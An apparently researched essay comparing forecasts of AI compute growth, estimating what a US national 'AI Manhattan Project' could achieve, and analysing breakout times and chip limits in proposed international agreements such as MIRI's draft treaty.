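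Epoch AI's starting point is a simple extrapolation:

years = ln(1,000 / 15) / ln(2.2) = 5.3

This gives a date of late 2030, counting from mid-2025. The growth rate comes from just two figures, OpenAI's compute spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025.

Epoch AI then adds about a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, so this rule by itself would add only 1.8 years. Most of the delay comes from investors, whom Epoch AI expects to fund one expansion, wait to see what its products earn, and only then decide on the next. A delay in one expansion therefore delays all the later ones.

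One way to reproduce Epoch AI's date is to treat each 2.2-fold increase as a separate decision. The first increase takes a year, and each later one takes about four months longer than the one before. Five increases take 8.4 years and bring the value of the stock to $773 billion. It reaches $1 trillion in late 2034.

The same calculation shows how much depends on the rule:

| Lead time added by each tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar stock |
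|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Early 2032 |
| 8 months | Mid-2033 |
| 1 year | Late 2034 |

Epoch AI itself considers four months plausible, which would cut the delay to little more than a year. If investors placed every order on the old schedule without waiting for results, even the one-year rule would delay the trillion-dollar stock only until the second half of 2032.

Epoch AI had some reason to expect caution, because investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. But Epoch AI also says its forecast could fail if investors learn to predict revenue from test results instead of waiting for a product, or if developers apply for permits before they have the money. The forecast covers a laboratory's whole stock of compute, so a laboratory could keep increasing its largest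 training run fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of it.

### Growth since the forecast

It is too early to tell whether Epoch AI was right. In the calculation above, the slower path is only four months behind the trend after two expansions, and a difference that small would be hard to see in outside estimates of OpenAI's compute.

So far, investors look less cautious than Epoch AI expected. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it on capacity not yet built, without waiting for its last expansion to pay off.

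If compute grows more slowly in the next few years, the cause will probably be construction and chip supply more than hesitant investors. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, so there was no sign of a slowdown by then. But the record for the largest site probably won't be broken until the second half of 2027.

AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Each year, chipmakers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area as the year before, and each unit of area would be 1.35 times as fast.

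Some of its numbers can already be compared with later estimates:

| | AI 2027 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12–16 million in operation |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million | 1.74 million |
| Spending in 2026 | $600 billion on AI data centers | $750 billion by the five biggest cloud companies, not all for AI |
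| Largest training run, end of 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The 1.6 million figure is calculated from AI 2027's estimate of 460,000 for OpenAI at the end of 2024 and its growth rate of 3.4-fold a year for the leading company. The forecast doesn't state it directly. The predicted training run comes from the main scenario, as quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027*.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, similarly found that compute growth was "mostly on pace", while the scenario's measurable predictions as a whole were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. The largest training run may have fallen behind the forecast. The group's best guess was that no leading company had run a much larger one than GPT-4.5's, but it was very unsure because companies publish so little about training.

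AI 2027 was wrong about what would cause shortages. It forecast that wafer supply was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before the end of 2027, because AI chips would need at most about 40% of TSMC's most suitable production lines. But by 2026 TSMC could not make enough 3-nanometer wafers for its customers.

The hardest part of the forecast to meet is 2027, when the world would have to produce 60 million H100-equivalents, up from 25 million in AI 2027's forecast for 2026. Nvidia will probably make only about a quarter more GPUs each year, so the average chip would have to become almost twice as fast in one year. AI 2027 expected Nvidia's Rubin generation to be 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell, so the target is possible, but only if most of the chips sold in 2027 are Rubins.

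### What a national crash program could buy

These forecasts assume that private companies keep competing. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches human abilities. Aschenbrenner had predicted in *IV. The Project* that Washington would start asking for one around 2026 or 2027.

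In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large such a project could become by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start it, pool private companies' chips, and spend as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. That spending would be about $122 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's share and $244 billion at Apollo's. They did not predict or recommend such a project.

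Their first calculation starts with the larger budget, spent every year for three years:

FLOP = hardware budget × operations per second per dollar × utilization × seconds

If 80% of the money goes to hardware and the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year from the H100's level, a 100-day run at 40% utilization in the faster 8-bit format would reach about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

They also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, which would total about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP under the same assumptions. This fits their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI had earlier examined whether ordinary growth could reach a similar size by 2030.

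The two methods agree because Apollo's share of the economy works out to almost the same amount as the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend on AI hardware anyway. Private spending has since risen well above that. A national project on Apollo's scale would therefore mainly put one organization in charge of chips that would otherwise go to several, rather than bring an unusual amount of new money into the chip market.

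Berg and Ho put the project's power demand at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. This is probably much too low, because their calculation multiplies by 40% for utilization, apparently assuming that a chip running at 40% of its maximum speed draws only 40% of its maximum power. Chips waiting for data still use a lot of electricity. Without that factor, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts. AI 2027's forecast implies about 17 gigawatts for the same number of chips, and Colossus 2's efficiency in late 2026 implies about 23 gigawatts before cooling.

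The difference matters because Berg and Ho concluded that power would not limit the project. They cited 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants due in 2027, which is enough to supply 7.4 gigawatts but not 17. They also suggested expanding Stargate Abilene with electricity from nearby power plants. At 18.5 gigawatts, this would take about 10% of Texas's generating capacity instead of the 2% they estimated. Even a government probably could not build a single site of this size by the end of 2027.

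### What emergency powers can speed up

A government could avoid most of the wait for power by using chips where they are already installed. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. If the world stock reaches the 40 million H100-equivalents that AI 2027 forecast for the end of 2026, these companies' share would be about 28 million. All the compute in Berg and Ho's estimate could therefore exist a year early.

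Gathering this compute into one training run would be much harder. Colossus 2, the largest site, has only about a twentieth of it. The rest is spread across many sites that use Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and nobody has shown that a single training run can use them all efficiently. Current users would also lose service. Berg and Ho estimate more cautiously that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

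Anthropic needed two to three months to take over most of Colossus 1 with the owner's help. If pooling compute for a national project took as long and the training run lasted 100 days, about half a year would pass between the government's order and the end of the run. Test runs would add more time. Berg and Ho note that GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than OpenAI expected, and a national project would attempt a much larger jump.

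For new sites, the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it require companies to fill its orders first. It used the act over 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating for its supplies. A priority order could get the government a gas turbine or a transformer years early, but the customer who had ordered it would have to wait. Berg and Ho believe the act would also allow the government to requisition electricity.

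Faster permits would help where paperwork is the last obstacle. A determined federal government could probably shorten its own environmental reviews, but it has less direct control over state and local permits, like the ones Texas stopped issuing in autumn 2026.

None of these powers would quickly produce more chips. TSMC's most advanced lines are already full, and new fabs take years to build. The government could order Nvidia to serve the national project first, but it has much less power over factories in Taiwan, memory makers in South Korea or ASML in the Netherlands. A war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons to start a crash program, could cut off most of the supply. A single project might also be managed worse than the best of several competing companies, and so lose some of the time it gained.

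### Breakout time

Other governments might want an agreement to prevent such a project. To judge how much protection it would give, they would need to know its breakout time, which is how long a party would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the rules.

The best-known model is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It limited how many centrifuges Iran could run to enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The aim was that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, so that other countries would have time to notice and respond. In simplified form,

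breakout time = (enrichment work for one bomb − work already done) / work per month

A limit on centrifuges reduces the work Iran can do each month, and a limit on its stockpile reduces the work it has already done. For AI, the corresponding formula is

breakout time = (FLOP needed − FLOP that existing models save) / (chips × speed × utilization)

The comparison with nuclear breakout is useful because chips, like centrifuges, come from a supply chain that governments can watch. The chip supply chain is in some ways easier to watch, since only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But an AI model can help its developer build the next one, while enriching half a bomb's worth of uranium doesn't speed up enriching the other half. Millions of AI chips and many powerful models also already exist, whereas Iran had no bomb when it signed the nuclear deal.

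A September 2026 proposal would require an AI breakout time, the time a violator would need to reach a dangerous level of AI, of at least two to three years. It defines that level as an AI that can improve itself without human help, or one that enables attacks with biological weapons. Because the limit would depend on breakout time, a model that is harmless in itself could still be too advanced to allow if a violator could get from it to a dangerous one within months.

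The author wants a breakout time of two to three years because the estimate could easily be wrong. Governments would still have time to act if an agreement aimed for three years and the real breakout time was one, but they might not if it aimed for one year and the real time was four months. The author considers a year the minimum because many governments and organizations make their most important decisions at yearly meetings.

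These are judgments rather than measurements, and the proposal leaves many details open. The author believed self-improving AI was only one to two years away at the current pace, so even freezing AI at its present level would give too little warning. A longer breakout time would require having fewer chips or permitting only weaker models. The author leaned toward destroying the weights of the most capable models, including GPT-6. Even that could not set anyone back further than the best open-weight model, because too many people have copies of it.

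### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years, or longer if they also enforced it elsewhere.

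The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.

The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. At that rate, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore start a run that should have been reported, but could not practically complete a forbidden one.

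Scher and colleagues also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and few private individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They chose not to set a lower threshold partly because smaller groups of chips are harder to find. They expect that inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably ones with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. In a closely related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's researchers note that 16 is twice the number described as clearly safe in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

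The draft limits training to 10^24 FLOP because models of that size were not expected to be dangerous with the methods of 2025. This limit is slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and leaves some room for better methods. The draft also limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, since many of them already exceed the 10^24 limit and are free to download.

### How long a violation would take

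A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, gives a sense of how much the number of chips matters. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization. The third column assumes methods that need a third as much compute, and the fourth assumes that an existing model saves 90% of the training:

| H100s | From scratch | With better methods | Starting from an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
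| 16 | 2,800 years | 940 years | 280 years |
| 10,000 | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | 165 days |
| 100,000 | 165 days | 55 days | 17 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 days | 5.5 days | 1.7 days |

The shortest times in the table are too optimistic, because even xAI took 19 days to start training after its first rack arrived. The table also leaves out test runs and the time needed to obtain the chips. Nobody knows whether a model of this size would be dangerous or whether that would take far more compute.

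The 90% saving is only an illustration. Starting from an existing model would save less if the forbidden capability depended mostly on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took more than two-thirds of the chip time for Reflection AI's model Beam, so a violator who started from pretrained weights would have saved less than a third of that time.

Better methods also help people who obey the limit. If the compute requirement kept falling threefold a year under an agreement, then in less than six years a two-year run on 16 H100s could match today's 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore also ban research into better training methods, which they consider unfortunate but necessary.

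Chips that remain in use for inference are the fastest route to a violation, because they already have power, cooling and network connections. A country with 1% of the compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 could complete the run in about 3.5 to 4.5 months, if it could connect the chips for training. Inspectors could slow this down by limiting the data that groups of chips can exchange with each other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this promising because each group could still run models that fit within it.

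Removing chips lengthens the breakout time in direct proportion. The largest number a country could keep is

chips = FLOP needed / (speed × utilization × seconds of breakout time)

To keep the breakout time for this run to at least two years, a country could have no more than about 23,000 H100s. For three years, the limit is about 15,000. With methods that need a third as much compute, the limits fall to about 7,500 and 5,000. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A breakout time of two to three years is therefore hard to reconcile with anything like today's use of AI, unless other governments can switch off a violator's chips soon after the violation starts.

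The MIRI draft relies on this kind of enforcement. Moving chips into declared facilities makes them easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable, though it doesn't make them slower. The draft also allows limits on yearly chip production so that no country can build up a large surplus before leaving the agreement.

A stricter agreement could require countries to destroy existing chips and close the factories. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure. This is plausible, since even TSMC needs years to build a single fab. They chose a milder agreement so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and they accept that it leaves less time to respond.

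### Objections and replies

A breakout time needs a definite end point, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which also calls for an international limit, gives 10^27 FLOP as an example limit for training, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Grok 4 would have been legal under the 10^27 FLOP limit but 500 times over MIRI's.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason to set a low limit, since setting it too high might be an irreversible mistake. Both proposals would also let an international agency tighten the limit as methods improve. This is a reasonable way to choose a rule, but it doesn't make the breakout times reliable. Every time in the table would be ten times as long if a dangerous model needed ten times as much compute as the example run, and a tenth as long if it needed a tenth as much.

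Governments also don't know how many chips there are or where they are. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their dataset included 20 to 37% of all H100s, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They relied on public sources, while a treaty agency could demand sales records and inspect sites. But even if the agency found 99% of the world's chips, the missing 1% could complete the example run within five months.

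Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory rather than looking for secret buildings, because only a few companies make the essential parts. Inspectors could start with large declared sites, while intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A single site just below that size would need more than four years to complete the example run from scratch, but less than six months if it started from an existing model that saved 90% of the training.

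Many of the tools for checking how people use the chips don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, although on-site inspectors could often take their place. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of little progress on security mechanisms built into chips and expected these to take another two to five years. Until then, an agreement would depend on countries letting foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

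Strict limits would affect many people who have no interest in superhuman AI. A standard Nvidia rack holds about 180 H100-equivalents, so a university or hospital that owned one would have to declare and might have to move it. Reflection AI's Beam, which is far from the frontier, needed more than three times the permitted compute for pretraining alone.

Scher and colleagues point out that owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, and that large data centers could stay where they are. The agency could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. These concessions would make the hardware limit easier to accept. They would do less for researchers, who would have to stop work on more efficient training methods and AI chips, or for companies, which could be ordered to switch off their chips whenever the agency wasn't sure how the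 chips were being used.
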